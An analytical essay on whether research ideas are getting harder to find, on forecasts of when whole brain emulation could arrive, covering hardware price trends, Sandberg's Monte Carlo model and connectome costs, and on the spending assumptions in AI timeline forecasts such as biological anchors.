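Some critics argue that ideas are not getting harder to find if the same number of researchers adds the same amount to a technology every year. Clancy illustrates this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Since yields grew from about 100 to about 150 bushels per acre, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1% a year. Bloom and colleagues count this as falling research productivity, which the critics dispute because the same effort still added about the same number of bushels each year.

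Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, puts the objection more sharply, calling it "rather odd" to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first. According to the comment, the number of researchers grew 25-fold. By that measure, each researcher was adding more than a million times as much density as in the early 1970s.

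The arrival date depends more on the shape of the curve than on the words used to describe it. With flat research, corn yields would take another 100 years to rise from 150 to 300 bushels an acre if they kept gaining 1.5 bushels a year, but only 70 if they kept growing by 1% a year. Yields keep rising in both cases, but the gap between the two dates is larger for higher targets. Reaching 600 bushels would take 300 years at 1.5 bushels a year and 139 at 1% a year.

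Constant absolute gains, which correspond to a β of 1, can even be the more pessimistic assumption. If chip density rose from now on by the same absolute amount each year, starting at its old pace, a thousandfold increase would take almost 3,000 years, compared with 41 years under the β of 0.19 estimated from Bloom and colleagues' figures. A forecaster who accepts the critics' definition would therefore need to check whether the corn pattern holds for another technology before applying it there.

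Corn is still valuable evidence because research on it actually stayed level for almost thirty years. The generalised Moore's law predicts a constant percentage improvement, but the growth rate fell by a third, roughly as the research equation with a β of 1 implies. This is only one crop, though, and farmers may also have benefited from advances made outside agricultural research.

Guzey and Rischel object that progress mostly comes from new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses. If a field can switch to a new approach whenever the old one gets hard, the record of any single approach will understate how fast the field will progress. Bloom and colleagues tested this with medicine, which has moved through antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy. Saving a year of life still took more and more research, measured by clinical trials and scientific articles. This suggests that switching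 has not been enough to keep a whole field's productivity constant, though a lucky switch could still speed up a particular technology.

Clancy's review finds few exceptions to the pattern that steady percentage growth needs rising effort. Studies of firms in China and Germany and of productivity in several other countries mostly fit it. The cause is less certain. Each improvement may be inherently harder than the last, or research institutions may have become worse at using their money. Companies have withdrawn from basic science, for example, and the scientific workforce has aged. If institutions are the cause, improving them could speed up progress in a field even if its budget never grows.

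### What additional researchers contribute

In his Overcoming Bias essay, Hanson argues that doubling the number of researchers in a field will probably double the number of papers but won't double useful progress. Where people have measured the relation, he writes, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. That is a λ of 0.5, which is within the range implied by managers' estimates of what a shorter schedule costs.

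He supports this by comparing countries. Formal researchers are a tiny fraction of the workforce. If progress rose in proportion to their number, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster than others, and he sees little sign of that. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country that does little research can grow by using other countries' discoveries. Research could therefore have a large effect on world growth even if national figures show almost none.

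Hanson also proposes measuring progress in doublings of the world economy, instead of effort or calendar time, since economies grow mainly through innovation. If each field keeps its place relative to the others, a technology twenty doublings away takes three centuries when the economy doubles every fifteen years, and less than two years when it doubles every month. By the same reasoning, it would take 700 years if the economy doubled every 35 years, as it does at 2% growth. If growth stopped permanently before the twentieth doubling, the technology would never arrive.

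The condition that fields keep their relative places is hard to meet. Hanson used past rates of progress to estimate that a typical subfield of AI was two to four centuries from human-level ability. AI has since progressed much faster, while the computation used for the largest models grew far faster than the world economy. Counting economic doublings works badly for a field whose share of the world's resources is rising quickly, though it may work better again once that share stops rising.

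## Simulated arrival dates for whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation requires a scan of a brain, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer fast enough to run the model. Nobody has a good record of progress in scanning or neuroscience, but computers have a long price history, so forecasters can estimate when a given sum will buy the required computer.

### The 2008 roadmap

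Sandberg and Bostrom made this calculation in 2008 for eleven levels of detail. Level 1 represents the brain as a few hundred abstract modules, and level 11 would track quantum interactions between molecules. An emulation can leave out finer detail only if that detail has little effect on what happens at larger scales. Nobody knows at which level, if any, the brain's finer detail stops mattering in this way. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, the consensus among the invited experts was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough.

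For level 5, the calculation divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments. Each needs about 1,000 operations per time step, with 10,000 steps a second, so an emulation that runs at the speed of a real brain needs 10^22 floating point operations per second (FLOPS).

Sandberg and Bostrom then extended two price trends. The amount of computation a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years on the slower trend, based on ordinary computers, and every 3.7 years on the faster one, based on supercomputers. The table gives the year each budget would first buy the processing power for one emulation.

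| Level | What it adds | FLOPS | Slower trend, $1 million | Slower trend, $1 billion | Faster trend, $1 million | Faster trend, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2023 | 2019 | 2008 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels | 10^22 | 2068 | 2049 | 2033 | 2022 |
| 6 | Metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 2087 | 2068 | 2044 | 2033 |
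| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 2093 | 2074 | 2048 | 2037 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2081 | 2052 | 2041 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2100 | 2063 | 2052 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2182 | 2111 | 2100 |

A budget a thousand times as large makes every date 19 years earlier on the slower trend and 11 years earlier on the faster one. The level of detail required matters more. If emulation needs level 6 instead of level 4, the date is 45 years later on the slower trend and 25 years later on the faster one.

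The dates on the faster trend are seven or eight years too early for the budgets at the top of the columns. They match a trend that starts from Roadrunner, a supercomputer that reached 1.7 × 10^15 FLOPS in 2008, at a cost of $1 million, but elsewhere in the roadmap Sandberg and Bostrom put its cost at about $100 million. Under their formula for supercomputer prices, $1 million would buy a level 5 machine in 2041, not 2033.

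Prices have since stayed much closer to the slower trend. Zanichelli and colleagues describe El Capitan, a supercomputer that reached about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPS in 2024, and put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million. At that cost, El Capitan would provide about 3 billion FLOPS per dollar. The slower trend predicted about 1 billion for 2024, and the faster one more than 200 billion. The slower trend also predicted that $1 billion would first buy a computer powerful enough for level 4 in 2023, which was about right.

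Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. In 2024, researchers used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains, but the neurons were highly simplified, and nobody has mapped all the connections in a human brain. The dates in the table are the earliest at which the hardware would be affordable, but emulation also requires a scan of the brain and the neuroscience to model it.

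Estimates of the computation needed have changed too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post with rough calculations made partly by an AI system, gives 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPS for a model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as moderately complex, about 700 times less than the 2008 figure for level 5. On the slower trend, this reduction brings the arrival date forward by 18 years, as would a budget 700 times larger. The newer model has only five compartments per neuron, or fewer than 10^12 for the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful emulation may need hundreds per neuron, and their model could not form new long-term memories.

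### A model that combines the uncertainties

The roadmap gives no probabilities for its levels, budgets or price trends. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined the uncertainties in a simulation. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each unknown quantity, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each in six steps:

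1. Pick a level of detail, usually close to level 5, and convert it into the computation needed, C.
2. Pick a computing budget, B, from a log-uniform distribution between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Pick a future path for price-performance, M(t). Each path is an S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of past computer prices, and it eventually levels off. The hardware is ready when M(t) × B reaches C.
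4. Pick a year within the next 30 in which large-scale research on scanning and interpreting brains begins. Scanning takes a random time from then on, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. If the draw is negative, the minus sign is dropped.
5. Pick the time that neuroscientists need to learn how to turn scans into a working model. It starts from the same year but has a standard deviation of 30 years.
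6. Take the latest of the three dates. Emulation arrives when the hardware, the scanning and the neuroscience are all ready.

Scanning gets the narrower distribution because Sandberg regards it as mostly engineering, comparable to the Human Genome Project. He considers the neuroscience the hardest part to estimate because forecasters will not know which past problems to compare it with until researchers have solved much of it.

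### The results

In the scenarios where emulation arrives at all, the median arrival date is 2064, with a quarter of arrivals by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. The probability of arrival before 2040 is 2.4%. Hardware is the last part to be ready in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of all scenarios, price-performance levels off too early for any emulation to be possible.

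The median of 2064 leaves out those failures. If we include them, only 40% of scenarios have emulation by 2064 and 60% by 2080, so the chance reaches 50% in the early 2070s.

In earlier versions of the model, Sandberg used computer prices that William Nordhaus published in 2001. With these data, the median is 2059 and the quartiles are 2047 and 2074, but 51% of scenarios never get enough computing power. The median is earlier than on the main data, but this is misleading because it excludes those scenarios. When hardware progress is poor, the scenarios that need a lot of computation drop out, and those that remain tend to need less and arrive early. On the main data, 60% of all scenarios have emulation by 2080, whereas on the Nordhaus data only 49% ever do.

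The order of the bottlenecks also changes with the Nordhaus data. Neuroscience comes last in 51% of scenarios, hardware in 32% and scanning in 17%. These shares must refer only to successful scenarios, because inadequate hardware also stops the 51% of scenarios that fail. If the shares in the main results also refer only to successful scenarios, hardware is the final obstacle in about two thirds of all scenarios with either set of prices.

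Some of the price paths are hard to believe. For 2100, the 90% range on the main data covers 37 orders of magnitude, and at its upper end a dollar buys 3 × 10^52 instructions per second. Sandberg quotes a physical limit of about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter, so a dollar would have to buy hundreds of kilograms of computer running at that limit. He fitted the curves to past prices and did not exclude such cases.

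Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 million instructions per second, which he equates roughly with level 7, but the roadmap's figure for level 7 is about ten million times lower. This may just be a slip in the units of the text. If the model used such high requirements, though, it overstates how often the hardware falls short.

Sandberg advises taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. The model is more useful for seeing how changing one of those guesses, such as the budget, affects the predicted date.

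### How many years a larger computing budget saves

Suppose that the computation a dollar buys doubles every h years, starting from M₀ today. The hardware is ready when M₀ · 2^(t/h) · B equals C, which happens after

T = h · log₂(C / (M₀B))

years. Raising the budget from B₁ to B₂ therefore saves h · log₂(B₂/B₁) years. A thousandfold increase equals about ten doublings of price-performance, so it saves 20 years if prices halve every two years.

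| Time for the price of computation to halve | Years saved by ten times the budget | Years saved by a thousand times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 years (faster trend of 2008) | 4 | 11 |
| 2 years | 7 | 20 |
| 5 years | 17 | 50 |
| 10 years | 33 | 100 |

The slower prices fall, the more time a larger budget saves. A project can also save time by needing less computation. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so $1 million should buy the computer for a mouse emulation in the same year that $1 billion buys one for a human emulation. An emulation that ran at a thousandth of normal speed would need a thousandth of the processing power but the same amount of memory.

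Economic growth makes little difference while prices fall quickly. If the required computer costs 33 million times a project's budget and prices halve every two years, the project can afford it after 50 years if its budget stays flat, or after 47 years if its budget grows by 2% a year along with the economy.

These savings apply in full only if hardware is still the last part to be ready. Suppose a project could afford its computer in 2070, while the neuroscience will be ready in 2060. A thousandfold budget makes the computer affordable in 2050, but emulation still arrives in 2060. In the 43% of successful scenarios where scanning or neuroscience comes last, more money for computers saves no time. Hardware is often very cheap by then, and $1 million may be enough to run many emulations at once.

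Money enters the model only through the computing budget. Scanning and neuroscience take random amounts of time, whatever the project's funding. Sandberg suggests adding real funding data and a budget for scanning in a later version. A project with $1 billion for computers would probably have more money for microscopes too, and it might not wait for large-scale research to begin at a random date. In the model, that research begins after 15 years on average, so starting it at once would bring the scanning and neuroscience dates forward by an average of 15 years, even if the researchers worked no faster.

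The model also counts only processing power, because Sandberg expected sufficient memory to be available many years earlier. In the 2008 roadmap, $1 million would buy the memory for level 5 in 2019, long before it would buy the processors. For mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory capacity and the connections between chips to be the main hardware bottlenecks. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, but the speed of data transfer has grown only 1.6-fold between chips and memory and 1.4-fold between chips. If performance per dollar improved at the same rates, a budget a thousand times larger would make sufficient processing affordable 13 years earlier, memory access 29 years earlier and connections between chips 41 years earlier.

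Memory is also the main cost in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. A single emulation running at normal speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses. At the post's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $175 million to $700 million a year, near the top of Sandberg's budget range.

Electricity could limit how much time a large budget saves. Sandberg combined his scenarios with projections of how efficiently computers will use energy. Most emulations needed far more power than a human brain, and some needed more than the world's electricity production in 2010. The model leaves out energy costs, which matter most for a project that buys its hardware early, because early chips are less efficient and the project needs more of them.

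### When computers stop getting cheaper

If price-performance levels off completely, waiting no longer helps, and only a larger budget can make the hardware affordable. The Nordhaus data come close to this case. By 2100, nearly all the paths have slowed a lot, and in the median path a dollar buys roughly 10^16 additions per second. If we count an addition as one floating point operation and use the roadmap's requirements, a level 5 computer costs about $1 million and a level 6 computer about $1 billion. A project with $30 million could run an emulation at level 5 but might never be able to run one at level 6.

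Robin Hanson criticised this part of the first version in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*. He found it very implausible that artificial computing would soon and permanently stop getting cheaper while it still cost far more than biological brains. He also pointed out that a project budget that never grows seems to imply the end of economic growth.

The second objection is stronger. An emulation has to calculate what a brain's molecules and cells do on their own, so it could cost more than a brain even on excellent computers. But a fixed limit of $1 billion makes sense only if society stops getting richer or spends a shrinking share of its wealth on emulation.

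Suppose the price of the required computer stays at $1 trillion forever. A $1 billion budget that remained a constant share of an economy growing by 2% a year would reach $1 trillion after about 350 years. If the world instead spent 0.4% of its output in one year, the share of American output that Apollo took at its peak, the economy would only have to grow to two and a half times its current size, which would take 46 years. The computer would remain affordable even if growth then stopped.

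Greater wealth cannot make up for every increase in the level of detail, though. Each year the world economy produces about 100,000 times Sandberg's largest budget, so spending all of it would increase the affordable computation by only five orders of magnitude. That is more than enough to go from level 5 to level 6, or from level 6 to level 8, but not from level 9 to level 10, which needs 10^13 times as much computation.

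### Why the exponential version gives a later date

Sandberg considers the effect of wealth in an appendix. His S-shaped curves assume that physical limits create a minimum cost per operation. These limits apply to each kilogram of computer, so a richer society can still get more computation by buying more hardware. Sandberg notes that his assumption may be too pessimistic, because a sufficiently rich civilisation might be able to afford vast amounts of resources.

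He then replaces the S-shaped curves with exponential ones, which never level off. Any amount of computation eventually becomes affordable, but the median arrival date moves from 2064 to 2115, with quartiles of 2101 and 2129. Hardware is now usually the last part to be ready.

Emulation arrives half a century later with the exponential than with the S-shaped curve because of how each fits the price data. Computers had improved faster since about 2000 than over the record as a whole. The S-shaped curve can follow this recent acceleration before it levels off, whereas a single exponential has to match the slower long-run average. Under the exponential, price-performance therefore grows more slowly through the decades in which most of the original scenarios succeed. Sandberg changed the price curve but not the budget, so the date of 2115 does not show how greater wealth would affect the timing.

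A steeper exponential would give earlier dates. Sandberg could have fitted one to recent years only, but he points out that a forecaster who chooses where the recent period begins can get nearly any growth rate.

A better test of wealth would keep the S-shaped curves and let the budget grow with the economy. Some of the scenarios in which hardware comes last would then succeed earlier, and some of the 20% that now fail would eventually succeed. Most of these new successes would come late, so the median date among successful scenarios could become later even though no scenario had slowed down. For example, if all of the failing 20% succeeded after 2080 and the other dates stayed the same, the median would move from 2064 to the early 2070s.

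## What money could speed up in brain emulation

Sandberg's simulation gave scanning and neuroscience random completion dates that did not depend on the budget. Cost estimates published since 2023 better indicate which parts of the work would go faster with more money.

Brain emulation has little funding at present. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at an average of roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. Most of the money goes out in small academic grants, and the yearly total equals about 1% of the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The definition of basic neuroscience must be narrow, because the NIH alone spends billions of dollars a year on research into the brain and nerves. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* guesses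 that funding specifically for emulation is in the low tens of millions.

Researchers have to scale their methods up enormously to get from a fly brain to a human brain. The volumes in the table come from *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024). The neuron counts come from *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) by Max Schons, who led the 2025 report.

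| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.0175 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1,200,000 mm³ |
| Largest detailed scan so far | whole brain | about 1 mm³ | about 1 mm³ |

An emulation needs a connectome, a complete map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them. Researchers make one by imaging a dead brain and tracing the neurons through the images. They also need recordings of activity in living brains, and a model that fits all these data.

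### Imaging: more microscopes, less time

In the standard method, technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Different microscopes can work on different slices, so a laboratory with twice as many microscopes should finish in about half the time.

Collins and colleagues describe electron microscopes at Princeton that cost about $500,000 each. The team that built them estimates that four microscopes, running 65% of the time, could image a cubic millimetre of brain in 37 days. One microscope would need 4 × 37 = 148 days, or 74,000 days (about 203 years) for a mouse brain of 500 mm³.

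| Microscopes | Purchase price | Time for a mouse brain | Time for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2 million | 51 years | 120,000 years |
| 20 | $10 million | 10 years | 24,000 years |
| 200 | $100 million | 1 year | 2,400 years |
| 2,000 | $1 billion | 5 weeks | 240 years |
| 50,000 | $25 billion | – | 10 years |

(Collins and colleagues give 0.69 years for a mouse brain with 200 microscopes, but their figure leaves no time for repairs and other interruptions.)

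Imaging therefore has returns to parallel effort, λ, close to 1. The serial time is also short, because the chemical preparation takes weeks. Slicing is slower. One of the automated slicers that Collins and colleagues describe would take 8.6 years to cut up a mouse brain, but a laboratory can also buy more slicers.

The purchase price leaves out staff, buildings and maintenance, which can cost much more than the microscopes. According to Schons, a 2023 estimate by the medical charity Wellcome put imaging for a mouse connectome at $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. That is $10–15 million per microscope, though each would be about twice as fast as the ones at Princeton.

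Better methods can save as much time as a much larger budget. The Princeton microscopes are about seven times as fast as a system from 2020, at twice the price per microscope. Expansion microscopy might bring a larger gain. It swells the tissue with a gel until the connections between neurons are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Collins and colleagues calculate that one $300,000 light microscope could image an expanded mouse brain in 4.7 years, compared with 140 years for one electron microscope running continuously. A laboratory would have to spend about 50 times as much on equipment to match that speed with electron microscopes.

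This calculation assumes a microscope and a degree of expansion that nobody had yet tested together. Researchers also had no reliable way to cut an expanded brain into blocks small enough to image. Even if both problems were solved, $100 million worth of these microscopes would take 34 years to image a human brain. Collins and colleagues therefore advise funders to explore newer methods, such as X-ray imaging, before investing heavily in a human connectome. If a funder bought 50,000 electron microscopes today, many of them might be obsolete in ten years.

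### Tracing: from proofreaders to software

After imaging, software follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two, and human proofreaders correct the mistakes. Proofreading takes far more work than imaging. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse connectome with 2023 technology would take about 100,000 person-years. According to Schons, Wellcome estimates that this step would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years.

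Those 100,000 person-years come to about three hours per neuron. Schons reports that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the whole brain would take 1.4 million person-years. The published costs may therefore be too low for a project that relied on human proofreaders.

Proofreaders can work in parallel, as microscopes can. If Wellcome is right that proofreading a whole mouse brain would take 100,000 person-years, 10,000 people could finish in ten years and 100,000 in one, not counting training. But better software has saved far more labour than any funder is likely to pay for. Proofreading a fruit fly neuron took 11.2 hours in a 2018 project and 19 minutes by 2021, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that Schons says reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total would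 fall to 1,250 person-years, or 250 people working for five years.

The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a random combination of proteins, which appears under the microscope as a distinctive set of colours. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, predicts that this will cut the cost of a mouse connectome 100-fold and make one possible within five years. He writes for E11 Bio, which was looking for partners. He says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, but the share in his own breakdown is between 86% and 95%.

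| Estimate for a mouse connectome | Cost | Duration | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | $7–21 billion for proofreading, $200–300 million for imaging | up to 17 years | human proofreaders |
| Collins and colleagues, 2024 | at least several hundred million dollars | the next decade or so | fully automatic tracing |
| Payne, 2024 | a hundredth of the cost at the time | 5 years | coloured neurons and new software |
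| Schons, 2026 | about $100 million | 5 years | expansion, coloured neurons and new software |

The estimated cost of mapping a mouse connectome fell roughly a hundredfold in three years, but nobody has tested the lower figures on a whole mouse brain. The New York Times (2025) reports that the US government began a $100 million effort in 2016 to scan one cubic millimetre of tissue. Schons expects the same sum to pay for 500 times as much, though the earlier project also recorded the neurons' activity. He estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions. The NIH's slower programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033.

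Payne's schedule also depends on exponential growth. E11 Bio planned to increase both the volume it images and the number of colour combinations it can distinguish about tenfold every year. If that growth stopped after three years, both would be at about a hundredth of their planned levels by the end of year five.

Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion, by multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by about a thousand. To map a human connectome for $1 billion, each neuron would have to cost about one cent. For rodents, proofreading alone currently costs about $1,000 per neuron.

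### Recording: one living brain at a time

A wiring map shows which neurons are connected but not how strongly they respond to each other, so researchers also record neurons in living animals. They use electrodes, or make active neurons glow and film them. A larger budget pays for more animals and longer recordings. It does much less to increase the share of one brain that researchers can record at once, because electrodes damage the tissue they pass through and microscopes cannot see neurons that are too deep.

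The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, or about 1% of the brain, about 20 times a second. Schons estimates that researchers need 200 measurements a second from all 70 million neurons, which is 700 times as much data. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, complete recordings would be about 40 years away for a mouse brain and about 85 for a human brain. They may take even longer, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep such recordings of mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

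Money achieves more with small animals. A group from Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons writes that this took hundreds of attempts and cost more than $10 million, but that further datasets should be much cheaper. But even in *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, the best recordings capture only half of them. The worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and no software can yet follow all the shapes its body makes.

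For mammals, researchers hope to avoid complete recordings of brain activity by inferring a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which they can study in dead tissue. They would learn the rules linking these features to activity in flies or fish, where they can measure both, and apply them to larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. He thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show how much data it needs, but nobody knows whether the rules will carry over to mammals.

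### Building the model: which details matter

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to building a model. More programmers and computers would not solve this problem. A gaming computer is already fast enough for a brain the size of a fly's. A wiring map isn't sufficient either. Researchers published one for the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and there is still no faithful emulation of the worm.

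A fly model from 2024 predicted some behavior correctly from little more than a map of neural connections. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its builders took more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections from the fly connectome and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections. The model's predictions about feeding and grooming were right in 91% of 164 tests. But the model cannot learn, its neurons are silent unless stimulated, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how neurons behave. Nobody knows which of these missing features a faithful emulation would need.

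Learning may be the hardest of them to add. Imaging individual connections under a microscope destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot watch the same connections change over several days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining different neurons at different times. It roughly estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. The neurons need one to three months to mature whatever the budget, but laboratories can grow many at once. The larger uncertainty is how many measurements are necessary. If researchers choose the wrong things to measure, they may have to repeat the whole set.

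### The whole project on a flat budget

Schons wants researchers to emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons before they try a mouse, and a mouse before they try a human. By his optimistic estimates, the small animal would take three to eight years and cost about $100 million, a mouse would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He writes that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. This emulation would be a generic human brain put together from many donors, without any particular person's memories.

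His budget for the whole human emulation is lower than his estimate for the connectome alone at current prices, so he must expect prices to keep falling. If they do, the project needs more funding than now, but that funding doesn't have to grow exponentially. Suppose the project costs $40 billion. Even if emulation received all of the $0.5 billion a year now spent on basic neuroscience, reaching that sum would take 80 years. A flat $2 billion a year, only about 0.002% of world output, would take 20 years. If the project cost ten times as much, the same budget would take 200 years.

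Money could not shorten the project indefinitely, because researchers have to learn from each animal before moving on to the next. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the steps that must happen in sequence would take in an extreme case, where superintelligent AI does all the thinking and a funder spends around $10 billion on equipment. Neurons would still have to mature, and someone would have to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain to scan it. The post's estimate is about six months if nearly everything works the first time and, more realistically, over a year. Schons expects AI to help less, because chemistry, physics and years of hands-on training would still slow the work.

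### What the forecasts assume

In Sandberg's simulation, emulation arrives when the slowest of three parts is ready, but a real project would depend on many more technologies. *Will We Hit a Wall?*, a 2013 paper, argues that most forecasts of brain emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies involved. A slow technology missing from a forecast could make emulation arrive later than predicted. For example, a forecaster who counted only microscopes would expect 200 of them to deliver a mouse connectome in about a year, although 100,000 person-years of proofreading would remain.

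The paper also argues that forecasters can find such bottlenecks even when their estimates are poor. For example, if they expect three technologies around 2050 and a fourth around 2090, an error of ten years in each date doesn't change which comes last. Extra money would then bring emulation forward only if it sped up the fourth.

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, judged that emulation would most likely exist by 2063. The two factors they considered most uncertain were whether engineers would develop advanced, tiny probes that collect data from neurons inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. Funding was not one of them. Progress on probes has been slow since. Electrodes still record from at most a few thousand neurons at a time, and the newer plans rely mostly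 on scanning dead tissue.

The forecasting site Metaculus gives a later date. On 16 October 2025, a page for Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) showed a community forecast of November 2073 for the first full emulation of a human brain, with a range from 2042 to 2207. The 173 forecasters were not asked to assume any particular budget, so the range reflects their disagreements about funding as well as science. The date is close to the even-odds date from Sandberg's simulation, but this is weak confirmation at best, since some of the forecasters had probably read his work.

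### Whether to pay for it now

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most negative recent assessment. It estimates that $100 million spent before AGI arrives would bring emulation forward by only about a week. The post expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. AI systems would then quickly redo most of what human researchers had achieved, so most of the early work would be wasted. The post also estimates diminishing returns, with $10 million saving 0.15 months, $100 million saving 0.3 and $1 billion saving 0.5.

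The post then estimates how much that week would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. It counts a benefit only if governments agree to pause AI development, emulations help during the pause, and the pause would otherwise have ended just before the emulations were ready. Multiplying rough guesses for each condition gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million. This makes early spending a poor way to reduce that risk, but the estimate is little evidence about whether money would speed up emulation in a world without AGI. The post accepts that funding on the scale of current AI investment would bring emulation meaningfully closer.

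People who want a larger programme also hope for benefits such as studying brain diseases and testing some treatments on a computer. *The Mind of a Mouse* reports that an advisory committee to the NIH, which included some of the paper's authors, named a mouse connectome as a transformative project. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that small academic grants are badly suited to work that needs large teams of engineers. They want specialised research organisations with reliable long-term funding. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* adds that a single funder can make an unusually large difference in such a small field. The possible projects it lists range from workshops for about $100,000 to an international human emulation project for more than $10 billion, which it places a decade or more away.

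The small size of the field also limits how quickly it can use more money. A $100 million grant is several times what emulation seems to receive in a year, and Schons writes that researchers need years or decades to acquire the practical skills. If the money all arrived at once, some of it would probably go into higher salaries for the same few people, as Goolsbee found with federal research money. The same grant could pay to train new researchers if it were spread over ten years.

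The case for a larger programme is strongest for small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers could record, scan and model many flies or fish, then leave out one kind of data at a time to see how much worse the emulation becomes. If a few kinds of molecule are enough, Schons's budget for a human brain looks more plausible. If hundreds are necessary, as he thinks possible, a funder would find that out before paying to scan a mammal's brain with the wrong method.

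## AI forecasts in which spending growth slows

Brain emulation has never had a large budget, whereas spending on AI is very large and still growing quickly. Many AGI forecasts assume several more years of that growth, so their dates depend on when the growth ends and how much progress continues afterwards.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the "biological anchors" forecast. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and when a developer could afford that much. She based her six estimates of the amount on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, or the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that, in the forecast, better algorithms, cheaper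 computation and a greater willingness to spend eventually make the training possible.

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* describes Ajeya Cotra's spending path. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and this figure doubles every two years until about 2040. Growth then slows as spending approaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy. Once spending reaches that limit, in the early 2040s on these numbers, it grows only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. The forecast's median date of about 2050 therefore falls in the slow period.

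The spending limit has a surprisingly small effect because effective compute keeps growing quickly after spending reaches it. Cotra also assumed that a dollar would buy about 32% more computation each year, and that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year regardless of research spending. Effective compute therefore grows about 2.4-fold a year before spending reaches the limit and about 1.8-fold a year afterwards. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% would delay a date in the slower period by only about four years.

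Cotra's spending forecast has held up well. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares it with the answers of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, in a 2022 tournament. Their median answers implied that the most expensive training run would cost about $35 million by the middle of the decade. The largest runs have cost about $500 million, which is half of Cotra's figure and 14 times the superforecasters' figure.

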